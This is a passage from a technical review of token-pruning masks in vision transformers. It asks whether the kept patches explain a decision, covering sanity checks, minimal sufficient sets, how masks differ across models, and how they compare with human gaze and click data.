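The closest test of a model that discards patches is in *Iterative Patch Selection for High-Resolution Image Recognition* (Bergner, Lippert and Mahendran, 2022), by the group that later developed Token Cropr. The test uses large images that contain five handwritten digits, three of them the same, and 50 noisy lines on an otherwise empty background. *Processing Megapixel Images with Deep Attention-Sampling Models* (2019) introduced an earlier version of this task.

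The model divides the image into 3,481 overlapping patches and encodes each one separately with a small convolutional network. It keeps the patches with the highest learned attention scores, and only these reach the transformer layer that combines them for classification. The patches exchange no information before this selection, so the discarded patches cannot affect the encodings of the kept ones.

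| Patches kept | Most common digit | Largest digit | Topmost digit | All digits present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, selected | 97.5% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| 100, random | 33.8% | 34.9% | 29.1% | 0.9% |
| 900, random | 82.5% | 78.5% | 77.6% | 47.0% |

Five selected patches were much more useful than 900 random ones, so the selector must usually have found digits. But Bergner and colleagues measured only accuracy, not how often the kept patches contained all five digits. Three of the five digits are identical, and the model can list the digits present after finding only one of those three, so a correct answer does not show that the mask kept all five. Bergner and colleagues also warn that the attention scores cannot yet be used to detect objects.

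None of these planted-answer tests examined the masks of a pruned vision transformer. Cao and colleagues measured where pruned models keep patches, but they used photographs with human annotations. At a keep rate of 0.5, attention-based selection kept 62.3% of the patches inside the boxes around objects, Token Cropr kept 64.2% and their own method kept 66.1%, compared with 50% for random selection. The boxes mark where the objects are, but they don't identify which patches determined an answer.

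A test of DynamicViT could hide five small digits in an image of 196 patches, each digit within a single patch. A random mask that kept 67 patches would include all five digits only about 0.4% of the time, so a good selector would be easy to distinguish from chance. Because the keep rate is fixed, the model would also have to keep at least 62 irrelevant patches, so the test could show whether the mask misses relevant patches but not whether it excludes irrelevant ones. If the model still identified digits more often than chance after dropping their patches, information about them must have passed into other tokens or into the choice of patches.

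### Randomising the model's weights

A model-randomisation check doesn't require knowing the right patches in advance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. If a map hardly changes once all the weights are random, it cannot depend much on what the network learned.

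Several explanation methods for vision transformers pass weight-randomisation checks. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows example maps for DeiT-S that break down as the weights become random. Jeanneret and colleagues found low similarity between HiT's maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong patches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient for this reason.

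Fitted masks need two checks, one on the classifier and one on the network that makes the masks, because that network has its own weights. *T-TAME* (2024), which trains an explanation module for an already trained classifier, randomised the classifier in one test and the module in another, and the maps changed sharply both times. Nalmpantis and colleagues ran neither check on Vision DiffMask.

The check is also a poor way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that random noise minimises the expected value of a common similarity measure, so noisy maps get the best scores. A pruning model that drops tokens at random would pass easily, although its masks explain nothing. Two unrelated masks of 67 patches out of 196 share about 23 by chance, so any comparison would have to allow for that overlap.

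None of these checks covered pruned vision transformers either. The usual procedure randomises the layers one by one, starting with the last. DynamicViT makes its first mask before block 4, so randomising blocks 12 to 4 would leave that mask unchanged, even though the model's answers would by then be meaningless. The mask would still correctly record which tokens the network dropped at that stage, but it cannot depend on what the last nine blocks do with the remaining tokens.

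## How many different masks would support the same decision?

The redundancy in the earlier photograph of two dogs can also occur with a single dog. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its body alone, two masks of the same photograph can both be sufficient without sharing any patches. A reader can learn nothing from either mask about the part it leaves out.

### Minimal sufficient sets

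Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for the smallest groups of patches that preserve a network's confidence. A set of patches N is a minimal sufficient set if

p(ŷ | only N) ≥ 0.9 p(ŷ | x), and p(ŷ | only n) < 0.9 p(ŷ | x) for every smaller set n inside N

where x is the whole image and ŷ the predicted class. Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a dog's head, its body, its legs and some grass. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, so a sufficient set has to reach 0.81.

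| Visible patches | Probability of "dog" | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.85 | Yes, minimal |
| Body | 0.50 | No |
| Legs | 0.40 | No |
| Grass | 0.05 | No |
| Body and legs | 0.84 | Yes, minimal |
| Body and grass | 0.52 | No |
| Legs and grass | 0.42 | No |
| Body, legs and grass | 0.84 | Yes, not minimal |
| Head and any other patches | 0.85 or more | Yes, not minimal |

The two minimal sufficient sets are the head alone and the body with the legs. A pruning model that keeps two of the four patches has six possible masks, four of which are sufficient. One of those four keeps the head and the grass, so it discards a minimal sufficient set (the body and legs) and keeps a patch that belongs to neither set.

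No single patch is necessary in this example. Without the head, the probability is still 0.84, and it falls below 0.81 only if the body or the legs are also removed. A necessity test can detect such a case. If the discarded patches alone reach the threshold, they contain at least one minimal sufficient set that has no patches in common with the mask. If they don't reach it, other sufficient sets may still combine discarded patches with kept ones.

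### Counting the sets in photographs

Shitole and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal sufficient sets of patches for VGG, an older convolutional network. About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of at most 10 of the 49 patches. In a photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough for VGG to classify it confidently.

The paper is less clear about how often an image has multiple sets that share no patches. It reports an average of up to 1.87 such sets per image, but its breakdown for the same search lists 79% of images with only one and 15% with two, which would put the average nearer 1.2.

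Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used the same definition to compare 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the hidden patches. They also removed patches one at a time from each minimal sufficient set and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least half the original probability. The table shows six of the networks. A distilled network has also learned to imitate a second network, here a convolutional one.

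| Network | Minimal sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with features borrowed from transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
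| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it adds up evidence from many patches, so that losing one lowers its confidence only a little. They call it disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough for its decision. The undistilled transformers and ConvNeXt were more compositional, while the newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers were more disjunctive.

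Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation, which rescales the values within each token, with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across many images. The number of smaller sets fell by almost 80% in versions of both ConvNeXt and Swin, so attention was not the main cause.

The counts in the last column depend heavily on how the experimenter hides patches. With grey patches instead of blurred ones, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374, still well above ResNet50's 234. Larger sets also have more subsets to count. A set of eight patches contains 254 smaller non-empty sets, compared with 62 for a set of six.

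The number of minimal sufficient sets varied less, at roughly 7 to 13 per image for every network tested. The search tries only a small fraction of possible combinations, so the true numbers are probably higher. Many of the sets may overlap, however.

For DeiT-S, the usual starting point for pruning, a typical image therefore had about nine such sets, each covering about a sixth of the image. A pruning mask that keeps 67 of 196 patches covers a third of the image, so it can contain one or two of these sets and parts of others. The mask doesn't show which patches belong to which set.

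### Overdetermined decisions

Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Xie and colleagues apply the idea to images in which several small regions each lead to the correct class. Their method, ViT-CX, makes about 63 soft masks per image from a vision transformer's features and records the network's score for the class under each one. For ViT-B, the average score across an image's masks was above 0.9 for 21% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

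That share is only a rough measure of overdetermination, because the masks are graded and a high-scoring mask may leave much of the object partly visible.

Overdetermination can ruin an explanation that adds up the results of many masks. The usual formula gives pixel x the value

S(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is how visible the pixel is under mask i, and sᵢ is the network's score with that mask. Suppose every mask scores 0.95. A pixel visible in 40 masks gets 38, and a pixel visible in 10 gets 9.5, even though neither mattered more than the other. The map then shows mainly how often the masks happened to cover each pixel.

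Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing S(x) by the pixel's average visibility, which gives the two pixels equal values. On DeiT-B, the correction lowered the area under the deletion curve from 0.303 to 0.211 and raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.727 to 0.802, both of which are improvements. But the corrected map is still a single map, so it can't show that the head and the body would each be enough on their own.

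### What "sufficient" can mean

Whether a set of patches is sufficient also depends on what the other patches may contain. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three definitions, all of which require the predicted class to stay the same:

- Baseline sufficiency: the other features take fixed values, such as black.
- Probabilistic sufficiency: the other features take random values from a chosen distribution, and the class stays the same with at least a set probability.
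- Robust sufficiency: the class stays the same whatever values the other features take within a permitted range.

In the four-patch example, the dog's head might be sufficient against a grey background but not if another patch could show a cat's face.

No known algorithm can find the smallest sufficient set in a reasonable time in every case, under any of the three definitions. Bassan and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for common neural networks under the baseline definition and at least as hard under the other two. Even a close approximation to the smallest size is hard to guarantee. An image of 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible masks, so methods that search a trained network have to accept sets that may be larger than necessary.

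Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to produce a sufficient set along with its answer. The network gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 and selects those that score at least 0.5. It then classifies the image again with the other pixels replaced. The training loss is

L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card

where L_pred penalises wrong classes, L_faith penalises a second answer that differs from the first, and L_card penalises large selections.

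The definition of sufficiency strongly affected the size of the sets. On MNIST's handwritten digits, networks trained for baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency selected 23.7%, 0.65% and 1.4% of the pixels, respectively. Each selection preserved the prediction for at least 96% of test images under its own definition.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained for robust sufficiency selected 0.46% of the pixels, and these passed the sufficiency test for 81% of images. Its accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The test allowed each unselected pixel to change by at most 0.12, so the rest of the photograph remained recognisable. The result therefore does not show that the network could classify images from the selected pixels alone.

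The sets for MNIST may also be tiny because the choice of pixels encodes the answer, as it did in L2X. They average 0.65% of the pixels, or about five, and the same network both selects the pixels and classifies from them.

These experiments did not include vision transformers. The method also produces only one set per image, and that set can be small without being the only one.

### Do masks stay the same when the model changes?

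If a mask identified the only patches that could support a decision, similar models should produce similar masks. Haurum and colleagues tested this with their ten token-reduction methods on ImageNet, NABirds (bird photographs), and COCO and NUS-WIDE (where an image can have several labels).

They first changed the keep rate and measured what share of the smaller mask's patches was also in the larger mask. This share was consistently high for Top-K, EViT and DynamicViT, which keep a fixed number of patches. It fell quickly towards the lowest possible value for ATS, whose sampling is designed to spread out the kept patches. Lowering the keep rate in the fixed-rate methods therefore mostly removes patches from the same selection.

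Changing the size of the network had a much larger effect. With the same method and keep rate, the masks from the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT overlapped very little for all the pruning methods. Two random masks of 67 patches are expected to share about 23 by chance, which gives an overlap of 0.21 (shared patches divided by combined patches). For masks of 137 patches, the chance overlap is 0.54. A given overlap is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement at a high keep rate.

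The three networks were also trained separately, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from size and how much from variation between training runs.

K-Medoids and DPC-KNN, two methods that merge patches, group similar patches and choose one as the centre of each group. At keep rates above 0.25, networks of different sizes formed similar groups but chose different centres. If pruning works similarly, many of the differences between masks could be swaps between near-duplicate patches.

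Haurum and colleagues compared the masks with fixed patterns that keep the patches nearest the centre of the image, and found very little overlap. Averaged over a whole dataset, however, the masks did favour the centre, and these averages were similar across datasets, perhaps because photographers compose their pictures in similar ways. We can therefore learn little about any one decision from an average mask.

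The fixed patterns also show how much redundancy depends on the task. The table gives accuracy for DeiT-S, where the fixed pattern is circular.

| Keep rate | ImageNet, Top-K | ImageNet, fixed circle | NABirds, Top-K | NABirds, fixed circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 79.2% | 77.4% | 80.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 72.1% |
| 0.25 | 72.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% | 64.3% |

At the lowest keep rate, ignoring the image's content lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on ImageNet but by 12 points on NABirds, where the model has to distinguish 555 kinds of bird. Many different masks can support the answer "bird", probably far more than can support "song sparrow".

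### Evidence from newer models

Work since 2025 has found similar redundancy in other networks, although it does not repeat Haurum and colleagues' comparison of network sizes. *DORA* (He, Chen and Kang, 2026) trained a pruning policy for four frozen vision transformers, including ViT-L and DINOv2. It then removed the same number of tokens from each image at each block, but varied the rule for choosing them. Random choice was just 1.6 to 1.8 points less accurate than the learned selector. A rule based on attention was 0.9 to 3.5 points less accurate than the learned selector, so it did worse than random choice on at least one network.

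*How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for choosing image tokens for the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. One uses the class token's attention, and the other selects a varied set that suits the question. When each rule kept 128 of 576 tokens, accuracy differed by at most 1.3 points on four sets of questions, but the overlap between the selections was only 0.30 to 0.39 (about 59 to 72 shared tokens, compared with 28 for random selections). With 64 tokens, the overlap fell to between 0.18 and 0.26.

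The two selections gave similar accuracy, but the model was not always right on the same questions. On one set of questions, with 64 tokens, the model was right under a version of one rule and wrong under a version of the other in 13.4% of cases. For two runs of the attention rule with different settings, the figure was only 2.4%. Song and colleagues conclude that the rules preserve different useful evidence. The comparison favours that conclusion a little, because the two attention runs probably kept mostly the same tokens. A better control would be two random selections that overlap as little as those made by the two rules.

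They also found that changes that should not matter, such as a different padding colour or slight noise, altered the attention ranking. Attention to tokens on informative regions stayed stable, while attention to other tokens rose and fell. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing those with unstable attention reduced accuracy less than removing those with stable attention. A patch that drops out of the mask when the padding colour changes is therefore less likely to have been important.

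Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared minimal sufficient sets of pixels across image classifiers and found statistically significant differences between architectures in the sets' size and position. ConvNeXt and EVA (a family of large vision transformers) differed most from the others. The sets were larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

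### Arbitrary masks or different evidence?

When two models produce different masks for the same image, each mask may be an arbitrary choice among many that would have supported the same decision, or the models may have used different evidence.

The second explanation cannot apply to the original decision when two selection rules are applied to the same frozen network, as in He and colleagues' experiment, because the network made that decision once, on the whole image. If the network gives the same answer with either selection, both are sufficient and neither can be singled out as the reason. Wyatt and colleagues found consistency across pruning depths in DINOv3, but that result also concerns a single network, so it does not settle whether another network would rely on the same patches.

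With two different networks, either explanation is possible. One way to investigate is cross-testing, which means making a mask or heatmap with one network and trying it on another. Jiang and colleagues revealed pixels in the order given by each network's heatmap and measured how quickly the other networks became confident. On a scale where 0 is a fully blurred image and 1 is the whole image, DeiT-S scored 1.01 with its own heatmaps, 0.95 with those of its distilled version, 0.85 with ResNet50's and 0.79 with ConvNeXt-T's. ResNet50 scored 0.93 with its own heatmaps and 0.76 with those of DeiT-S. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the families of networks sometimes use different features, though a heatmap optimised on one network has an advantage on that network.

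*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) points more towards arbitrary choice. It fitted masks that keep 10% of the pixels, and masks fitted to ConvNeXt-Tiny worked at least as well on ViT-S as masks fitted to ViT-S itself. ViT-S retained 60.3% of its original probability with the ConvNeXt-Tiny masks, 58.8% with its own, and 51.6% with random ones.

But cross-testing measures sufficiency. A network that can classify from another's patches did not necessarily use them when it had the whole image. A more decisive test would take two networks, A and B, that give the same answer with different masks, and separate the patches that only A kept from those that only B kept. The experimenter would change what each group shows in the full image and rerun both networks. These invented numbers show the fall in the probability of the original answer:

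| Patches changed | Different evidence: A | Different evidence: B | Arbitrary choice: A | Arbitrary choice: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept only by A | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Kept only by B | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

If the networks use different evidence, each is more sensitive to the patches in its own mask. If the choice of patches was arbitrary, both networks respond about equally to the two groups. Both might also respond mainly to A's patches, which would suggest that B's mask left out the evidence B was using.

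Redundancy can hide the effect of changing one group of patches, because the other group may compensate. In the four-patch example, replacing only the head or only the body would barely affect the answer. The experimenter should therefore repeat the changes with random sets of the remaining patches hidden and average the results, as in computing Shapley values.

The test also needs a second copy of A, trained from a different random start. Jain and colleagues' experiment with twin networks suggests that even such copies can differ in what they rely on. If two copies of A differ as much as A and B do, the difference between A and B is not evidence that size or architecture changes what a network uses.

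## Do the kept patches match what people look at or mark?

Researchers have often compared human gaze with attention maps, but rarely with the patches that a vision transformer kept. An attention map gives every patch a score, while a mask also depends on the model's cutoff for keeping patches. Both comparisons measure plausibility, so even a perfect match would not show that the kept patches determined the model's answer.

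### Four kinds of human data

What counts as relevant to people depends on what they did with the image:

- Object outlines show where the object is. Annotators trace all of it, including parts that nobody needs in order to recognise it.
- Free-viewing fixations show where people look when they have no task. (A fixation is a short pause of the eyes at one point.)
- Task-driven fixations show where people look while they search for something, name it or describe the scene.
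- Diagnostic clicks show which regions people believe identify the object.

In a photograph of a gull beside a man eating chips, the outline would cover the whole gull. Someone with no task might look mainly at the man's face, and someone naming the bird might look at its beak and legs. Someone clicking on diagnostic regions might choose only the head. A mask that kept only the gull's head would agree well with the clicks but badly with the free-viewing fixations.

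*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the task changes where people look. Forty-nine students viewed 200 photographs, each containing at least one person. Of these students, 27 said what someone in the picture was paying attention to, and the other 22 described the scene. The two groups' average gaze maps for the same photograph had a correlation of 0.66. The gaze maps of two people doing the same task agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.27, so no model could match every person closely.

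Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) took the diagnostic clicks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* from two games. In both, one player selects regions of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. These regions appear on a blank canvas, and the other player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. In Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, both players are people. In ClickMe, which covers 196,499 images, the neural network VGG16 names the object.

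Each pixel's relevance is the probability that a player clicked it. Players mostly chose animals' faces and the useful parts of objects, such as the spade of a shovel. ClickMe's maps may partly reflect what helped VGG16. Both games also record what people believe is important, which may differ from what they need.

### Scoring agreement on a patch grid

The simplest score for comparing two sets of patches is the overlap used earlier, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of shared patches by the number in the combined set. Suppose people mark 40 of 196 patches, the model keeps 67, and 30 patches are in both sets. The combined set has 40 + 67 − 30 = 77 patches, so IoU is 30/77 = 0.39. A random mask of 67 patches would share about 40 × 67/196 = 13.7 patches with the marked ones, for an IoU of about 0.15.

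The highest possible IoU in this example is 40/67 = 0.60, because the fixed keep rate makes the model keep 67 patches and people marked only 40. A low IoU may therefore reflect the keep rate more than the model's ranking of patches. It helps to report separately that the mask kept 75% of the marked patches and that people had marked 45% of the kept ones.

Studies of gaze usually rely on scores designed for graded maps:

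- Correlation measures how closely the values of the two maps rise and fall together. Rank correlation uses only their order.
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. For a mask, this equals (h − k)/√(k(1 − k)), where k is the share of patches kept and h is the share of fixations on them.
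- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked patch has a higher value than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. It has nothing to do with the deletion curves described earlier.

The table applies these scores to the same example, assuming that fixations fall evenly on the 40 marked patches.

| Score | This mask | Random mask | Best mask of 67 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
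| IoU | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Correlation | 0.44 | 0 | 0.70 |
| NSS | 0.86 | 0 | 1.39 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Real gaze can cover far fewer than 40 patches. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, gaze was as concentrated as if it had been spread evenly over 18 of the 196 patches in one task and 26 in the other. With 18 marked patches, a 67-patch mask could reach an IoU of at most 0.27.

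### Centre bias

People tend to look at the middle of a picture, where the subject often is, so a mask can match human gaze without using anything in the image. In the example above, a fixed block of 67 central patches might cover 27 of the 40 marked ones, for an IoU of 27/80 = 0.34. The model's mask would then have an IoU 0.24 higher than a random mask's but only 0.05 higher than the central block's.

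Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) measured this effect in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*. (The first author is not the Pan of IA-RED².) They used Gaze-CIFAR-10, which records people's eye movements as they recognise small photographs, and compared scanpaths, or sequences of fixations, on 9,116 images. A policy that looked at the exact centre 12 times got an NSS of 1.15, and one that looked at a corner got −0.05. They also trained agents to classify each image from a series of small crops. None of the agents in their main results had an NSS above 0.44, so by this measure the agents' scanpaths were less human-like than repeated fixation on the centre.

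Two controls can reveal centre bias. The first replaces the model's mask with a central mask of the same size, as in removal tests. The second replaces the human data with data for a different image, which still reflects people's general preference for the centre but not their response to the image being tested.

Fel and colleagues used a similar control, the average of the ClickMe maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested matched the clicks on individual images better than this one fixed map did.

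### IA-RED² and object outlines

Pan and colleagues compared IA-RED² with other methods on ImageNet-Segmentation, a dataset of object outlines. They measured overlap by mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the IoU for the object and the IoU for the background. IA-RED² scored 49.42%, raw attention 46.37%, Grad-CAM 41.31% and LIME 33.94%.

A map that labels every pixel as background can score surprisingly well on mIoU. If the object fills a third of the image, the map's IoU is 67% for the background and 0 for the object, so its mIoU is about 33%. The comparison also had no control map that marks the centre of the image.

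They scored the second selector's graded output, not the binary mask, so the result doesn't show how closely the kept patches follow the outline. The lead over raw attention also depends on which block supplies the attention. The last column below gives ImageNet accuracy after they used that block's attention to drop 30% of the patches and retrained the network.

| Source of attention | mIoU | Pixels labelled correctly | Accuracy after dropping patches |
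|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 37.1% | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Second block | 46.4% | 67.9% | 78.4% |
| Third block | 42.6% | 71.9% | 79.3% |

Pan and colleagues chose the second block as their baseline because its attention matched the outlines best by mIoU. The third block labelled more pixels correctly than IA-RED² did (70.4%). But the second block gave the lowest accuracy after pruning. The differences in accuracy are small, and attention from later blocks takes more computation, but the results give no sign that a closer match to the outline means a better choice of patches.

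These scores measure plausibility because the annotators drew the outlines without reference to any model. An outline also treats every part of the object as equally relevant, even if the network needs only the head.

Two studies described earlier did compare real masks with the position of the object: Aniraj and colleagues used the outlines of birds to assess iFAM, and Cao and colleagues used boxes around objects. (Off-box mass also uses boxes, but it measures where tokens affect the answer, not which ones a mask keeps.)

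### Attention maps and human gaze

Christian and colleagues compared their gaze recordings with attention maps from four captioning models. In each model, an encoder represents 196 positions in the image, and a decoder attends to those positions as it generates each word of the caption. The four models pair each of two encoders, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, with each of two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes words one at a time). None of the models discarded patches, so the study did not test token-selection masks.

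The table gives agreement as a percentage of the average agreement between two people. The last column converts the spread of attention into an equivalent number of evenly attended patches.

| Encoder and decoder | Agreement when judging someone's attention | Agreement when describing the scene | Equivalent number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 88.8% | 89.0% | about 195 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81.3% | 82.5% | about 195 |
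| Convolutional, transformer | 73.8% | 60.3% | 91–118 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 56.6% | 46.8% | 121–148 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18–26 |

The models that agreed best with human gaze spread their attention almost evenly over the image. They could still rate highly because the score was a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences between patches. A pruning rule that kept the top third of patches in such a map would select them by tiny differences in attention.

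The percentages also make the agreement look more impressive than it is. For the transformer decoders, Christian and colleagues reported results for the attention head that best matched human gaze, so a typical head would probably do worse. On the description task, the best of the four models did no better than GBVS, a simple method for marking regions that stand out from the rest of the image. Their baselines did not include a map that simply marks the centre of the image, so centre bias may account for some of the agreement. They also did not test whether the attended regions determined the captions.

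Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tested the same explanation maps for both faithfulness and agreement with people. They applied seven methods to vision transformers that processed every patch, so these methods too produced maps rather than masks. One image set had 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, with gaze data from people identifying the architectural style. Another had 1,000 images sampled from SALICON, a large collection that recorded mouse movements as a substitute for gaze.

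The table shows four of the methods on the buildings. RFEM-Class, the paper's own method, combines attention across layers, weights it by its effect on the class score, and keeps only unusually high values. AttnLRP traces the prediction backwards through the network.

| Method | Correlation with gaze | AUC for gaze | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
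| RFEM-Class | 0.489 | 0.807 | 0.878 | 0.282 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.410 | 0.702 | 0.848 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.573 | 0.820 | 0.414 |

RFEM-Class did best on every measure here, but AttnLRP shows that a method can match human gaze poorly and still do well on some tests of faithfulness to the model. Its AUC for gaze was the second lowest of the seven methods, while its deletion score was the third best. In another removal test, which compares removing the most and the least important regions first, it scored 0.90, almost equal to RFEM-Class at 0.92. However, AttnLRP had by far the worst insertion score, so the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results.

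The results also depended on the choice of gaze score. On SALICON, AttnLRP's maps had a correlation of 0.673 with the human data, just behind the best method at 0.676, but their AUC was 0.494, slightly worse than chance.

A method can do well on both faithfulness and agreement with human judgements just because the network and the people rely on the same thing. In a photograph of one large building, both probably rely on the building. Tests on such images can't show whether a map that matches human judgements would still be faithful if the network had learned a spurious cue.

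Ayyar and colleagues also ran the removal test on a map that marked only the centre. It scored higher than one of the explanation methods on both the buildings (0.13 against 0.07) and SALICON (0.01 against −0.07). They reported no gaze score for this map, so it is unknown how much centre bias contributed to the agreement with people.

### Patches and glimpses that a model selects

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) uses masks that actually remove patches from the input. (A saccade is a rapid eye movement between fixations.) The method runs DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, on the whole image and finds the patch with the most attention. It keeps the 3-by-3 square of patches around that patch, suppresses the area in the attention map, and repeats this up to ten times. DINO then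 classifies the image from the kept patches alone.

They compared these masks with patches selected by two other models, GBVS and UNISAL, rather than with recorded gaze. UNISAL is a network trained to predict where people look, and earlier research had found that it predicts gaze better than DINO's attention does. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, however, the patches selected by DINO gave about five points higher accuracy than those from either alternative throughout the sequence. This suggests that looking where people look is not the best way to find useful patches.

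DINO's squares overlapped less than UNISAL's and so revealed more of the image, which may explain part of this lead. But DINO also did best when a separate network, ResNet-50, classified a single crop covering about 2% of the image. UNISAL's crop was more useful than a central crop, and GBVS's was less useful. DINO had the advantage of training on ImageNet, which UNISAL used only to pretrain part of its network.

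Dallain and colleagues conclude that being more human-like is not necessarily an advantage for classification. They measured how useful the patches were for a second classification, so their experiment does not show what caused the original decision on the whole image.

Hard-attention models classify an image from a sequence of small crops, called glimpses, and use what they have processed so far to choose the next one. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) presents such a model, which learns from class labels without any gaze data. Each glimpse combines a sharp crop with a wider, low-resolution view. The model does select parts of the image, but it can still use some information from areas it did not select. It also processes its glimpses with a convolutional network, so they are not a vision transformer's token-selection mask.

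They compared the glimpses with human scanpaths on Gaze-CIFAR-10. Their summary score, the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS), comes from the companion paper on centre bias:

GCS = average of (model's score − central policy's score) over four measures + 0.1 × similarity of movement

The four measures are NSS, AUC and two that compare fixation sequences. The calculation first rescales each measure so that a policy that always looks at a corner scores 0 and an exact copy of the human scanpath scores 1. Another person's scanpath would not score 1, so the scale does not show how closely two people would agree.

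| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | GCS |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA with a pretrained feature extractor | 76.1% | 0.080 |
| EVA without its convolutional feature extractor | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| EVA with only the feature extractor added | 70.0% | −0.023 |

Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi describe an "alignment tax", in which higher accuracy makes scanpaths less human-like. The last two rows fit this description. But the trade-off is not inevitable, because the complete model was both more accurate and slightly more human-like than the version without the feature extractor.

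The movement term, which is never negative, also contributes a good deal to the positive scores. With the companion paper's reference values, EVA's four centre-corrected scores average about −0.02. If both papers used the same references, EVA did slightly worse on average across these scores than a policy of always looking at the centre, although its movement was more human-like. Its NSS was 0.48, compared with 1.15 for the central policy.

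In the companion paper, the most accurate agent was right 65.3% of the time and had a GCS of 0.006, while the most human-like was right 58.5% of the time and had a GCS of 0.029. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi ran most of these experiments from a single random start, so small differences may not be reliable.

EVA's agreement with people was weaker in another test, on photographs of everyday scenes. A version trained to classify the images had an NSS of 0.31 when compared with the gaze of people searching for a particular object. Gazeformer, a model trained on human gaze, scored 1.96. The difference between classifying an image and searching it for an object may explain much of this gap.

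Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, call the tokens that their model selects "fixation points", which can suggest a resemblance to human gaze that nobody has measured. The model applies a real binary mask at each block, but unselected tokens skip only that block and can return in the next. Akkaya and colleagues show pictures of the selected points and one example of human eye movements, but give no score for the agreement between them. They also say that the model is inspired by human vision but isn't a faithful account of it. For instance, it selects many regions at once, whereas people look at one after another.

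None of these studies compared the masks of a pruning model such as DynamicViT with recorded gaze or clicks. ClickMe would make this comparison fairly easy because it covers ImageNet photographs. An experimenter could add up the clicks in each patch and compare the 67 patches with the most clicks to the 67 that the last mask keeps. Because the two sets are the same size, IoU could range up to 1, with about 0.21 expected by chance. Repeating the comparison with a central mask and with clicks from another image would show how much of the agreement was specific to the picture.

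### Does training towards human relevance help?

Before trying to improve agreement with people, Fel and colleagues measured it in 84 networks. For each network, they mapped how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and compared this gradient map with the ClickMe map by rank correlation. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. The highest agreement was only 38%. The most accurate network, a version of ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly but reached 22% agreement.

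They then trained four networks with an additional loss, called the neural harmonizer, that penalises differences between the gradient map and the clicks. The loss compares the two maps at several resolutions, after rescaling them and setting below-average values to zero, so training concentrates on the most important regions. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%.

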